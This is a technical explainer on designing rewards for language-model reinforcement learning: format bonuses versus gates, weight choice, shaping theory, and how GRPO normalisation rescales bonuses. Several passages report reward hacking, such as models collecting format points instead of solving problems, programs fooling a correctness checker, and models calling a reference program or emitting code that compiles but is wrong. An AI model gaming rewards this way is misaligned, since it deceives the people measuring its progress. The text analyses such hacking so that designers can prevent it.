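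Nearly all of the penalties' effect seems to have come from the simpler detector. In a separate test with several threshold settings, the share of outputs with too much text before the tags was 13% without the penalties and 2% with them. The similarity test flagged at most 1% of outputs even without the penalties. In a survey, 15 people preferred the penalised Llama model's responses to the original model's by more than five to one. That comparison reflects all the training the model received, so it doesn't show how much of the preference was due to the penalties.

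The published formula for Tarek and Beheshti's correctness reward also has no value for a correct answer in the wrong format, which is the hardest case to decide when combining the two rewards. The formula gives 1 to a correct answer in the right format, 0 to a wrong answer in the right format and −1 to a wrong answer in the wrong format.

### Three ways to combine the rewards

The simplest design adds a format bonus to the correctness reward. Another uses format as a gate, which is a rule under which one term pays only if another condition is met. Here, a correct answer earns its reward only if the output is well formed. A third design reverses the condition and pays the format bonus only when the answer is right. With a bonus of 0.2, the formulas are:

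- Added bonus: correctness + 0.2 × format
- Format as a gate: correctness × format
- Bonus only when right: correctness × (1 + 0.2 × format)

The scores below assume that the extractor can read the answer even in a malformed output.

| Output | Added bonus | Format as a gate | Bonus only when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well formed | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Right, malformed | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, well formed | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
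| Wrong, malformed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a strict extractor, the correct but malformed output scores 0 in every column because the program can't find its answer. The third design then gives 1.2 to well-formed correct answers and 0 to everything else, which is the same as the gate after group normalisation. The only remaining choice is whether a wrong answer in the right format should earn anything.

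*Magistral* (2025), a report by the French company Mistral on its first reasoning model, describes a reward in which an output must pass the format check before its answer is graded. The output must begin with a reasoning tag and contain exactly one pair of these tags. After the reasoning, a mathematics answer must include a box, and a programming answer must include a marked block of code. An output that fails any of these conditions scores 0. Otherwise it earns 0.1, plus another 0.9 if the answer is correct. A program counts as correct only if it passes all 20 randomly chosen tests.

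Magistral's four scores, in the order of the table, are 1.0, 0, 0.1 and 0. A correct answer receives credit only if its format is also correct, but correct format alone scores 0.1, so a well-formed wrong answer scores higher than a malformed right one. Two smaller terms adjust these scores: keeping the problem, reasoning and answer in one language adds 0.1, and a very long output loses up to 0.1, enough to cancel the format credit. The trained model's score on AIME 2024 rose by nearly 50%, but as with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that gain came from the whole training recipe.

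Other designs combine several quality checks and reward format independently of them. *SAIL-RL* (2025), which trains models that work with images and text, multiplies scores for deciding correctly whether to reason, for the reasoning and for the answer. The product has a weight of 0.9, and format adds up to 0.1 separately. A correct answer with irrelevant reasoning therefore gets only the 0.1 for format. *StructReward* (2026), for the same kind of model, gives 0.10 for format and 0.25 for a correct final answer. It adds up to about 0.86 for matching the reference solution's steps, but only if the final answer is right. A well-formatted solution with a wrong final answer therefore gets 0.10 out of a possible 1.21.

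Some length rewards also use the third design. *Think Right* (2025) gives its length reward only to correct answers, and in *TinyLLaVA-Video-R1*, longer reasoning raises the reward only when the answer is correct. The paper on GDPO also tests conditional rewards. GDPO is a variant of GRPO that normalises each reward separately.

Sometimes the task itself enforces the format. In *InftyThink+* (2026), the model reasons over several rounds, and software builds each new prompt from a summary in the previous output. If the format breaks, the software can't build the next prompt and the model never reaches an answer. *InftyThink+* argues that a separate format reward would be largely redundant and might train the model to match the template instead of reasoning better.

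### When format points replace solutions

The main argument for a gate is that a model may otherwise collect the format points and never learn to solve the problems. In a chapter on cold starts, Verma describes how the format reward climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. The run looks healthy because the total reward is rising. Verma recommends multiplying the correctness reward by the format score instead of adding the two, so that a wrong answer scores badly however well formatted it is.

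This is one practitioner's account, and the chapter doesn't name the model or give accuracy figures from before or after the change, so it doesn't show that multiplication fixed the problem. But the mechanism is plausible, and the small instruction-trained model that Han and colleagues tested behaved similarly. Verma later developed a smoother gate for a search agent, which had more ways to earn points.

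Better evidence on whether to add or multiply rewards comes from a reward unrelated to format. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a program that checks correctness with a discriminator, a network trained to tell model outputs from human examples. Whether the two rewards were added or multiplied made little difference on a bug-fixing task but a large difference on a programming version of Countdown, where the model could easily learn to fool the checking program and the discriminator could easily detect the result. Adding the rewards still gave solutions that fooled the program a positive score, while multiplying reduced it to zero. Multiplying by a second reward can therefore protect against a faulty correctness check, but only if the second reward detects outputs that exploit the fault. A format check usually can't, because an output that cheats may still be well formed.

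### When a gate removes the learning signal

Gating removes the format signal when it would be most useful, before the model gets many answers right. Suppose all four rollouts for a prompt are wrong and two are well formed. An added bonus gives scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, and GRPO makes the well-formed outputs more probable. The gate gives four zeros, as does a bonus given only for correct answers, so the model learns nothing from the group. If the designer added the bonus to get through a cold start, either scheme defeats its purpose.

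*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), a paper on training agents, derives the general relationship. When the reward is format multiplied by correctness, its average is

average reward = P(correct) × P(well formed, given correct)

When the correctness and format scores are multiplied, the reward for better formatting depends on how often the model is right. If the model is right in 1% of attempts, raising its format compliance from 10% to 20% adds only 0.001 to the average reward. If correct formatting instead adds a bonus of 0.2, the same improvement adds 0.02, however often the model is right.

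The formula also shows when a gate is harmless. If a model's answers are often right but seldom in the correct format, the first factor is large, and the paper concludes that early training will mostly improve the format. This is only a rough guide, because the formula compares how much each improvement affects the reward, not how easily the model can make it.

Suppose a model is correct in 10% of attempts and well formed in 5%, independently of each other, and each group has 16 rollouts. Only 0.5% of rollouts are both correct and well formed, so about 8% of groups contain one that passes a gate. With an added bonus, about 56% of groups contain at least one well-formed rollout, which gives the model a format reward to learn from. If compliance later rises to 95% with no change in accuracy, about 80% of groups will contain a rollout that passes the gate. A designer could therefore start with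 the added bonus and switch to the gate once the model has learned the format, although this is inferred from the arithmetic and has not been tested.

Verma's records show how common empty groups can be. In a run that trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward, about 70% of steps had a reward of exactly zero. The average reward was 0.48 in steps that contained both right and wrong answers. Verma nearly cancelled the run because it appeared to be making no progress. Adding a format gate can only increase the number of zero rewards.

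Additional reward signal is not always useful, however. *ExTra* (2026) rewards unusual solutions, but only if they are correct. When every rollout in a group is wrong, the bonus is zero by design, because it would otherwise reward varied ways of failing. An added format bonus has a similar weakness, since it doesn't distinguish a nearly correct solution from a hopeless one. Partial credit for progress on the task is more informative. *SpeechGym* (2026), which trains voice agents, adds 0.1 for each successful tool call and subtracts 0.1 for each failed one. Four failed runs that would otherwise all score 0 might then score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, depending on how many tool calls succeeded and failed in each.

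The gate can also be softer. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) multiplies its score for reasoning quality by several factors that can shrink it but never reach zero, so one fault doesn't erase all the credit. If a format check used a factor of 0.8 for malformed outputs, a correct but malformed answer would score 0.8 instead of 0. This is almost the same as giving a format bonus only when the answer is right, and it doesn't help when every answer is wrong.

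If correctness is a graded score, multiplying the format bonus by that score is also safer than giving the bonus only when the score passes a threshold. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that the two methods are equivalent when the reward is either right or wrong. In its experiments with a graded reward, versions with a threshold performed worse and made responses too short. Those experiments rewarded brevity, so they support multiplying a format bonus only by analogy.

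The best design therefore depends on how often the untrained model is right, measured with an extractor that doesn't need the format. If it is right fairly often, a gate or a strict extractor will usually teach the format without rewarding wrong answers. Mistral made correct answers more frequent by removing problems that its models never solved in 16 attempts. If correct answers are rare and correct, well-formed ones even rarer, a small added format bonus is reasonable. If the model is never right, easier problems are still the better remedy. The format bonus given only for right answers suits a designer who prefers tidy output but doesn't want to discard a correct solution over a missing tag.

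## Choosing the weight and working out what it rewards

A designer who adds a format or completion bonus to the correctness reward has to choose the bonus's weight, *w*. The weight can change which policy would earn the highest average reward, and it can also change what the model learns during training.

### The best policy for a perfect solver

Suppose that a right answer earns 1, a well-formed output earns a further *w*, and the extractor reads only well-formed outputs, so that every answer marked right is also well formed. Then:

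average reward = P(right) + *w* × P(well formed)

Neither probability can exceed 1, so no policy can average more than 1 + *w*. A perfect solver reaches that limit, and any policy that is sometimes wrong falls short of it. This holds whether the weight is 0.1 or 10. The same argument applies to a completion bonus if the model has room to finish every problem.

The ranking of single outputs doesn't depend on the weight either. A right answer earns 1 + *w*, a wrong but well-formed one earns *w*, and a malformed one earns 0. The weight matters when a model can't solve every problem, because training can then only shift the model between ways of working, each with its own mixture of right, wrong and unfinished outputs.

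### A careful attempt against a quick guess

Imagine a model with two ways of handling a problem. A careful attempt hits the token limit 40% of the time, and is right 30% of the time when it finishes. A quick guess always finishes but is right only 10% of the time. With a completion bonus of *w*, the average rewards are:

- careful attempt: 0.6 × (0.3 + *w*) = 0.18 + 0.6*w*
- quick guess: 0.1 + *w*

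| Completion bonus *w* | Careful attempt | Quick guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.78 | 1.10 |

Guessing earns more reward once *w* exceeds 0.2, even though it lowers the share of right answers from 18% to 10%. This happens with the checks and the extractor working correctly, because the reward gives finishing more weight than the designer probably intended.

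The break-even weight has a simple general form:

break-even *w* = accuracy lost by guessing ÷ completion gained by guessing

In the example, this is 0.08 ÷ 0.40 = 0.2. A designer who sets *w* to 0.2 therefore accepts losing 2 percentage points of accuracy for every 10 points gained in completion. If that trade seems bad for the product, the weight is too high.

The break-even weight depends heavily on the truncation rate, which is how often the careful attempt runs out of tokens. The next table varies only that rate and keeps the accuracy figures from the example (30% for a finished careful attempt and 10% for a guess).

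| Careful attempts truncated | Break-even *w* |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.70 |
| 20% | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.03 |

When more than two-thirds of careful attempts are truncated, guessing earns more reward on average even without a bonus, because so few careful attempts reach an answer. Raising the token limit may therefore do more to preserve careful work than adjusting the weight.

A penalty for truncation has the same effect as a bonus for finishing. Subtracting *w* from every unfinished output, instead of adding it to every finished one, lowers both averages by the same amount and leaves the break-even point at 0.2. Zhang and colleagues' image-question reward combines a truncation penalty with format credit, so finishing with a wrong answer can earn 1.2 points more than running out of tokens. With the accuracies in this example, that difference would favour guessing whenever more than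 about 13% of careful attempts hit the limit.

The break-even weight also depends on the difficulty of the problem. If the truncation rate is still 40%, and on a hard problem a finished careful attempt is right 5% of the time and a guess 1%, the accuracy gap is only 2 points (3% against 1%, counting truncated attempts as wrong) and the break-even weight is 0.05. On an easy problem where the figures are 90% and 30%, it is 0.6. A bonus of 0.1 therefore favours careful work on the easy problem and guessing on the hard one. Accuracy averaged over the whole dataset could hide this difference.

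A format bonus creates the same conflict only if the format competes with accuracy. Closing a pair of tags takes a few tokens, so normally a model can do it and still solve the problem. The conflict appears when the output limit is so tight that the model gets more reward by skipping the working.

### Bonuses smaller than the correctness reward

A common rule of thumb is that a bonus is safe if it is smaller than the reward for a correct answer. Kazakov and Javat (2026) state this rule explicitly in *Structure Over Scale*. They trained models with about 8 billion parameters on mathematics and gave a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer. They also gave 0.375 for closing the reasoning section and 0.375 for writing something after it. They kept this format reward, 0.75 in total, below 1.0 to prevent reward hacking and make correctness the priority.

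If the extractor can read malformed outputs, a right but malformed answer earns 1 and a wrong but well-formed one earns *w*, so the rule of keeping *w* below 1 guarantees that the right answer earns more. But this compares two single outputs, while the careful attempt and the quick guess each produce a mix of outputs. At a weight of 0.75, the careful attempt earns 0.63 on average and the guess earns 0.85. The careful attempt would earn more only if its truncation rate were below about 19%. Because the accuracy gap between two ways of working can be arbitrarily small, no positive weight is safe for every model and every problem.

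Penalties can also break the rule without the designer noticing. Kazakov and Javat subtract 0.3 when tags are missing or unclosed. A rollout that runs out of tokens during its reasoning takes this penalty and misses both format bonuses, so it scores 1.05 less than a finished wrong answer. That gap is larger than the reward for a correct answer. Their accuracy check removes the tags and reads the last box, so it can mark an answer that ignores the template. If such an answer earns neither format bonus, it scores 0.7 when it is right, while a wrong answer that follows the template scores 0.75. A designer should therefore compare the correctness reward with the difference between the best and worst format scores, including penalties.

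The results don't show whether the bound helped. Qwen3 8B reached 84.0% on a set of hard problems in its best run, so the bonus didn't stop it learning. Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B stayed below 4% on the same set. Kazakov and Javat suggest that the amount of earlier training explains the gap, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the weaker models were earning format points. The comparisons between training methods all used the same reward function, so they didn't test other weights. The training also used raw scores without dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO normally divides by each group's standard deviation, which can cancel out the weight entirely in some groups.

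### Extra rewards that can't change the best policy

Some additions are provably harmless in the first sense. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged whatever the task. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns a number called the potential, Φ, to every state that the system can be in. Each step then earns the change in potential:

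extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The simplest choice is γ = 1, which makes all rewards count equally.

If a coding agent earned 0.1 each time it repaired a failing test, it could keep collecting reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same test. Potential-based shaping prevents this by also subtracting 0.1 each time the agent breaks a test, so each cycle of breaking and repairing earns nothing overall.

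For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text so far. Suppose the potential is 0 at the prompt, 0.2 after the model closes its reasoning tags, 0.4 after it closes its answer tags, and 0 again once the output ends. The extra rewards are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4, which add up to zero. In general the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving:

total extra reward = Φ(end) − Φ(prompt)

If every finished output has the same end potential, all outputs for a given prompt receive the same total bonus, so the bonus can't change how they rank.

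A bonus on the finished output breaks this condition because it gives *w* to some finished outputs and 0 to others, and no later step cancels the difference. The 1999 proof also shows that for any extra reward that isn't potential-based, there is some task in which it changes the best policy. The bonus does no harm for a perfect solver, but for the limited model above it changes the winner once *w* passes 0.2.

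True potential-based shaping would have no effect in ordinary GRPO, because it adds the same constant to every rollout for a prompt, which cancels in the advantage. It can only help an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps.

### Why probable outputs attract more probability

Shaping theory describes where training should end up, assuming it gets there. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study the course of training itself. They prove that a change to the reward can slow learning even when it preserves the ranking of policies, and that a change that alters the ranking can be harmless or even useful.

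Their explanation starts with the logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability. In the simplest version of their model, improving one output has no direct effect on the logits of the others, and training changes each logit at this rate:

growth of an output's logit = its probability × its advantage

The advantage here is the output's reward minus the policy's average reward, with no division by a standard deviation. An output can quickly become more probable because its reward is high or because it is already common.

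One of their simulations starts with five outputs. The best has a probability of 5% and a reward of 1, a mediocre one has a probability of 50% and a reward of 0.8, and three bad ones share the remaining 45% and earn −1 each. The average reward is 0. The last column below is each output's logit growth minus the average over the policy (0.135), which gives the initial rate of change of each probability relative to its size.

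| Output | Probability | Advantage | Logit growth | Relative change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | −0.085 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | +0.265 |
| Each bad output | 0.15 | −1.0 | −0.15 | −0.285 |

The best output has the largest advantage, yet it becomes less likely. The mediocre output is ten times as common, so its logit grows eight times as fast. In the simulation, the policy concentrated its probability on the mediocre output and stopped improving.

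Shang and colleagues then lowered the mediocre output's reward to −1. This reduced the average reward to −0.9 and raised the advantage of the best output to 1.9, and its probability began to grow at a relative rate of 0.122. Although the new reward deliberately understated the mediocre output's quality, it sped up learning by moving the policy straight toward the best output.

This complicates the cold-start argument for extra reward terms. The version with the mediocre reward starts with much more variation (a variance of 0.82 against 0.19) but still learns more slowly. The variation disappears as the policy settles on the mediocre output.

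### When a bonus makes wrong answers better than average

A format bonus creates a related problem by giving a middling reward to wrong but well-formed answers, which have no real value. Shang and colleagues class this as a harmful error if the wrong answer is initially more likely than the right one and earns an above-average reward. This error can slow learning even when the right answer always earns more.

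With rewards of 1 + *w* for a right answer, *w* for a wrong but well-formed one and 0 for a malformed one, the condition is easy to work out:

advantage of a wrong, well-formed answer = *w* × P(malformed) − P(right)

If 1% of the model's answers are correct and half are malformed, any format bonus above 0.02 gives a wrong but well-formed answer a higher reward than average. If 5% are correct and 20% are malformed, the bonus must exceed 0.25 to do the same.

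The push toward wrong answers can also fade by itself. With a bonus of 0.1 and 1% right answers, it stops once fewer than 10% of outputs are malformed, because even correctly formatted wrong answers then score below average. In the idealised training that Shang and colleagues analyse, the average reward never falls, so an output that starts below average stays below it. They call errors on such outputs benign because those outputs generally don't become more likely.

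The model's behaviour before the push fades is harder to predict. If the probability goes to many different attempts at a solution, some of them may still be right. If it goes to one stock answer, such as a boxed 1, right answers may become too rare to turn up again in training.

### What Theorem 1 proves

Theorem 1 turns the stalling into a formal result. Call the best output B and the mediocre output M. Let *r* be the true reward, V₀ the average true reward at the start, and π₀(B) the starting probability of B. The mediocre output is better than average but worse than the best:

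V₀ < *r*(M) < *r*(B)

Now train the same starting policy twice. The first run uses the true reward, and the second gives M the lowest reward instead. Let t₁ and t₂ be the times the two runs need to bring the average true reward close to *r*(B), and in any case above *r*(M), so that always producing M doesn't count as success. The theorem says that for any length of time T, however long:

t₁ − t₂ ≥ T, if π₀(B) is small enough

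The proof shows that B keeps losing probability until M has almost all of it. By then the policy produces nearly the same output every time, so the updates become tiny and the policy escapes slowly. The first run takes time at least on the order of π₀(B)^(−14/13), and the second at most on the order of π₀(B)^(−1). If B starts out a thousand times rarer, the lower bound for the first run grows about 1,700-fold and the upper bound for the second 1,000-fold, so the guaranteed ratio between the two times grows only about 1.7-fold. The ratio can still become as large as you like if B starts out rare enough.

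The setting is far simpler than language-model training, with one prompt, a finite list of outputs, a policy with a simple linear form, and exact updates instead of estimates from samples. The detailed version of the theorem also requires narrow starting conditions. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the bad outputs must start with between 4% and 8% of the probability and the best output with less than about one in a million, which leaves M with more than 90%. The simulations still show the stall when the best output starts at 5% to 15%, so it isn't limited to the conditions of the proof.

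The theorem's conditions are more unusual when the format bonus is small. With rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0, as in verl's GSM8K example, malformed outputs must start with between 0.5% and 1% of the probability, and almost all the rest must be on one wrong, well-formed output. Such a model already follows the format almost every time, so it doesn't need the bonus. The theorem is therefore a good reason to remove the bonus once a model has learned the format, but it doesn't prove that a small bonus hurts a model that is still learning it.

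The simplest version also assumes that outputs are unrelated, but real outputs have a lot in common. If making M more likely tends to make B less likely, the delay gets longer, and from some starting points the policy never gets past M. If making M more likely also makes B more likely, learning the mediocre output can help the policy reach B. Shang and colleagues prove that when M and B are similar enough, a policy that gets no credit for M never comes close to the best reward.

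For format bonuses, how much the rewarded responses resemble correct solutions may matter more than the exact weight. Rewarding a full solution with a mistake in the last line could help, because it has a lot in common with a correct solution, whereas a boxed 1 with no working shares little except the box. This could explain why a mathematically trained model improved in the format-only experiments described earlier while a small general one collapsed, although nobody has tested this explanation.

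### Rewarding one constraint out of two

Shang and colleagues also ran an experiment with real language models. They added two constraints from IFBench, a test of instruction following, to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts, and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,000 steps. One version of the reward gave partial credit, 0.5 for each constraint the output met. The other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

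One pair of constraints required the response to start with a verb and each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Another required exactly 13 numbers and a new line for every word. When the model started out much better at one constraint than the other, as was presumably the case with the verb and the alphabet, partial credit could leave it following only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the model started out about equally good at both, either reward tended to work well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, trained on other pairs, showed the same pattern.

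However, the all-or-nothing reward was unreliable. Qwen3-1.7B learned both constraints in roughly half of the runs and neither in the rest. The outcome depended on whether the model happened to produce enough fully correct outputs early on, and it could vary even with a fixed random seed because GPU computations aren't perfectly repeatable. A team that can do several runs might accept those odds.

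The experiment's large samples also favoured the all-or-nothing reward. Each step used 16 prompts with 96 outputs each, or 1,536 in total. An output with a probability of one in a thousand would appear about 1.5 times per step, but only about once every eight steps if each prompt had eight outputs.

Partial credit did better in some cases. Two other pairs combined an easy constraint with a much harder one, and Qwen3-1.7B quickly learned both constraints from partial credit. The all-or-nothing reward worked for only one of these pairs. It often failed when the model almost never met both constraints at the start. A difference in starting difficulty is therefore a warning that partial credit may fail, but doesn't mean that it will.

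A format bonus resembles partial credit for meeting the easier of two constraints. In Shang and colleagues' experiment, meeting one constraint earned half of the full reward, whereas verl's example gives a wrong but well-formed answer a tenth. The experiment compared partial credit of 0.5 only with 0, so it provides little evidence about smaller weights.

They also cite earlier work in which a model almost never produced fully correct outputs at first. Starting with partial credit and then switching to an all-or-nothing reward gave better results than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout. This indirectly supports the earlier suggestion of switching from an added format bonus to a gate, although the partial credit was for partly correct outputs, not for format.

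### Hard problems in an easy format

A different derivation also points to hard problems as the weak spot. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, consider a reward of α for a right answer, β for a wrong but well-formed one and γ for anything else. They show that the update to the model's reasoning splits into two pulls:

- toward reasoning that leads to right answers, with strength (α − β) × P(right)
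- toward reasoning that leads to well-formed answers, with strength (β − γ) × P(well formed)

With α = 1, β = 0.1 and γ = 0, and 90% of outputs well formed, the strengths are:

| Share of right answers | Pull toward right answers | Pull toward well-formed answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.009 | 0.09 |

Correctness has six times as much influence as format on the problem that the model solves 60% of the time, but format has ten times as much influence as correctness on the one that it solves 1% of the time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model will tend to hack the reward on problems that are hard to solve but easy to format.

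The size of each pull depends on both its strength and how much the reasoning it favours differs from what the model already does. If every output is well formed, the second pull disappears, whatever its strength. The danger is greatest on hard problems where a noticeable share of outputs is still malformed, which agrees with the earlier formula for the advantage of wrong answers.

Giving wrong answers a negative reward doesn't solve this by itself, because only the gaps α − β and β − γ matter. Rewards of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.5 have the same gaps as 1, 0.1 and 0, and produce the same average update. To weaken the pull toward format, a designer has to narrow the gap between the rewards for wrong and malformed outputs, or widen the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers.

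Zhou and colleagues propose dividing each part of the reward by its own success rate:

corrected reward = (α − β) ÷ P(right) if the answer is right, plus (β − γ) ÷ P(well formed) if it is well formed

Under the corrected reward, a right answer to the hardest problem in the table would earn 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90 for correctness, and a well-formed answer would earn 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11, for format. The target mixture under the original reward is about 9% reasoning that leads to right answers and 91% reasoning that leads to well-formed ones. The correction changes these shares to 90% and 10% on every problem.

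The training software has to estimate both rates from the rollouts. When the true rate is 1%, a group of 16 rollouts contains no right answer about 85% of the time. The estimated rate is then zero, so the software can't divide by it, and no rollout receives a correctness reward. If one rollout is right, the estimated rate is 1 in 16 and that rollout receives 14.4, far less than 90. Larger groups give better estimates, as the paper notes. The corrected reward is a theoretical proposal, and the paper's main experiments test a different training method, so it is best treated as an idea to try. GRPO's group normalisation would rescale the corrected rewards again.

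### Setting a first value

A designer can estimate most of these quantities before training. To measure how much accuracy is lost for a given gain in completion, the designer can sample the untrained model with the real prompt and then with an instruction to answer briefly, and record how often each version is right and how often it finishes. If the short version finishes more often but is right less often, the bonus should be well below the accuracy lost divided by the completion gained.

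With 400 rollouts for each version and the rates from the careful-attempt example, sampling error alone gives the estimate a 95% range of about 0.08 to 0.32 around the break-even weight of 0.2. A bonus of 0.05 would be below this range, but one of 0.15 might favour guessing. Repeating the measurement on the hardest quarter of the problems is worthwhile because the break-even weight is likely to be lowest there. The test can't detect shortcuts that the model discovers only during training, so the designer should repeat it on a few later checkpoints.

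A format bonus has a second limit, P(right) ÷ P(malformed). If the bonus is below this limit, wrong but well-formed answers earn less than the average reward. A model that is right 4% of the time and malformed 40% of the time has a limit of 0.1. At a true cold start the limit is close to zero, so any useful bonus will exceed it. Training will then favour wrong answers in the right format for a while, so the designer should decide in advance when to remove the bonus, for example once 95% of outputs are well formed.

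## How group normalisation changes the weight

The previous section calculated break-even weights from average rewards, but GRPO trains on normalised rewards. Dividing by the group's standard deviation scales the format bonus by a different factor in every group, so the bonus's effective weight in the update differs from the weight the designer set.

### One bonus in two groups

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem. All four are wrong, but two are well formed and earn a format bonus of *w*, so the rewards are *w*, *w*, 0 and 0. The mean and the population standard deviation are both *w*/2. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The weight cancels out, so a bonus of 0.1 pushes the model toward the format as strongly as a bonus of 1.

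Now suppose that one of the two well-formed answers is right and *w* is 0.1. The rewards are 1.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.464. The advantages are about 1.73, −0.43, −0.65 and −0.65. The wrong but well-formed answer still ranks above the malformed ones, but its advantage is negative, so the update makes it less likely. In this group, only a bonus above 0.5 would give it a positive advantage.

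The next table shows how much advantage a wrong answer gains by being well formed.

| Format bonus *w* | All four wrong | One right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.21 |

Cutting the bonus from 1 to 0.01 almost removes its effect when the group contains a right answer, but changes nothing when every answer is wrong. The bonus therefore matters most on problems the model can't solve. If a model is right 10% of the time, 19% of groups of 16 and 66% of groups of four contain no right answer. Using small groups to save memory therefore also gives the bonus more influence.

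Something similar happens when every answer is right and only the minor reward terms differ. *ViRA* (2026) gives an example with 12 correct rollouts, one of which receives a tiny extra penalty. That rollout gets an advantage of −3.32, while a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right gets only −1. In general, if all but one of the rollouts in a group of G have the same reward, the remaining rollout's advantage is √(G − 1) if its reward is higher and −√(G − 1) if it is lower, however small the difference.

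This can be useful at a cold start. If all 16 outputs in a group have wrong answers but one is well formed, that one gets an advantage of 3.87, even if the format bonus is tiny. But a shortcut can get the same boost. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write fast programs for graphics processors. In early experiments with smaller models, including one with 7 billion parameters, many outputs simply called the reference program they were meant to replace. The researchers suggest that these were probably the only outputs with a positive reward, and that normalisation then reinforced them disproportionately. They didn't measure this effect separately. To address the problem, they used a stronger base model and gave a reward of 0 to any response that used the ready-made functions. They also tried rewarding programs that merely compiled or ran, but the model then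 produced programs that compiled but weren't correct.

The small constant that training software adds to the standard deviation makes the cancellation slightly inexact. With the constant of 0.000001 used by Wang (2026) in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, a bonus of 0.1 gives advantages of 0.99998 in the all-wrong group, and the bonus would have to fall to 0.000002 to halve them. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same result for a different extra reward, in training that uses the majority answer in place of a known solution. The weight nearly cancels when all responses agree with the majority, but generally not when they disagree.

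### Training runs with very small weights

Wang's experiments show that the cancellation can affect real training. The agents worked on text-based household tasks in ALFWorld and earned 10 points for completing a task. At each step they also predicted what they would observe next, and gained or lost a little reward as their prediction score rose or fell. Over a whole attempt at a task, this extra reward could not exceed its weight. Even so, training at weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 always ended with a success rate of 1% or less. The amplified advantages were between 7 and 9 in size at all three weights, with no trend. They could be this large because the software normalised the individual steps of four attempts together, up to about 200 steps at a time. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level seen in training without a prediction reward.

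A format term may be less dangerous. All of Wang's agents had a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, which resembles a format penalty and was normalised in the same way. The agents with only that penalty never collapsed. Wang argues that a reward's danger depends on how long it both varies within groups and dominates the advantage. The prediction reward kept varying until the agents had settled into a useless routine, whereas a format bonus has no effect once every output is well formed.

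In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues report a similar result for length. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with a bonus for short right answers and a length-dependent penalty on wrong ones. With a penalty weight of 0.01, a thirtieth of the bonus weight, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.8% to 65.8%. Accuracy ended at similar levels with weights of 0.05 and 0.10. All three runs with the penalty collapsed, but so did one of two runs without it, so the results are only weak evidence against the penalty. The explanation is also uncertain, because the published formula penalises short wrong answers most, while the derivation assumes a penalty on long ones.

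Small reward differences can also be mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in a normalised update, and this bound rises as the variance of the rewards falls. If everything else stays the same, the bound is 100 times as high for a prompt with a hundredth of the reward variance.

### Normalising each term separately

GRPO also loses information by adding the rewards before it normalises them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, illustrate this with two rollouts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the first rollout earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives the rollouts advantages of −1 and +1 in either case, although earning both rewards is presumably a better result. Totals of 1 and 2 also produce the same pair. (The paper gives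 ±0.71 instead of ±1 because it uses the sample standard deviation.)

*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO's advantages depend only on the weighted sum of the rewards, so GRPO can't distinguish two rollouts that reach the same sum in different ways.

GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, changes the order of the steps. It normalises each reward within the group, multiplies the results by their weights and adds them:

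combined advantage = correctness advantage + *w* × format advantage

It then normalises the combined advantages over the whole batch, which keeps their size stable when a designer adds more rewards. Before this step, the advantages in the two-rollout example are ±1 when a rollout earns one reward and ±2 when it earns both.

Normalising each reward separately doesn't preserve every difference. Liu and colleagues also describe three rollouts in which the first two earn only one reward and the third earns only the other. Each total is 1, so GRPO gives all three rollouts an advantage of zero, and Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would not. But the two sets of normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel, and GDPO's combined advantages are also zero.

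For a format bonus, the more important change is that the weight is now applied after the division. In the all-wrong group from the first example, a weight of 0.1 gives advantages of +0.1, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. In the group with one right answer, it gives about 1.83, −0.48, −0.68 and −0.68. In both groups, a wrong answer gains 0.2 by being well formed, whereas under GRPO it gains 2.00 in the first and 0.22 in the second. Multiplying the raw format reward by 0.1 before normalising it loses this benefit, because the division cancels the weight again.

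In the batch step, dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the weight *w* if no rollout in the batch is right, because only the format term varies. GDPO therefore controls the size of the bonus relative to correctness only when some groups in the batch contain both right and wrong answers.

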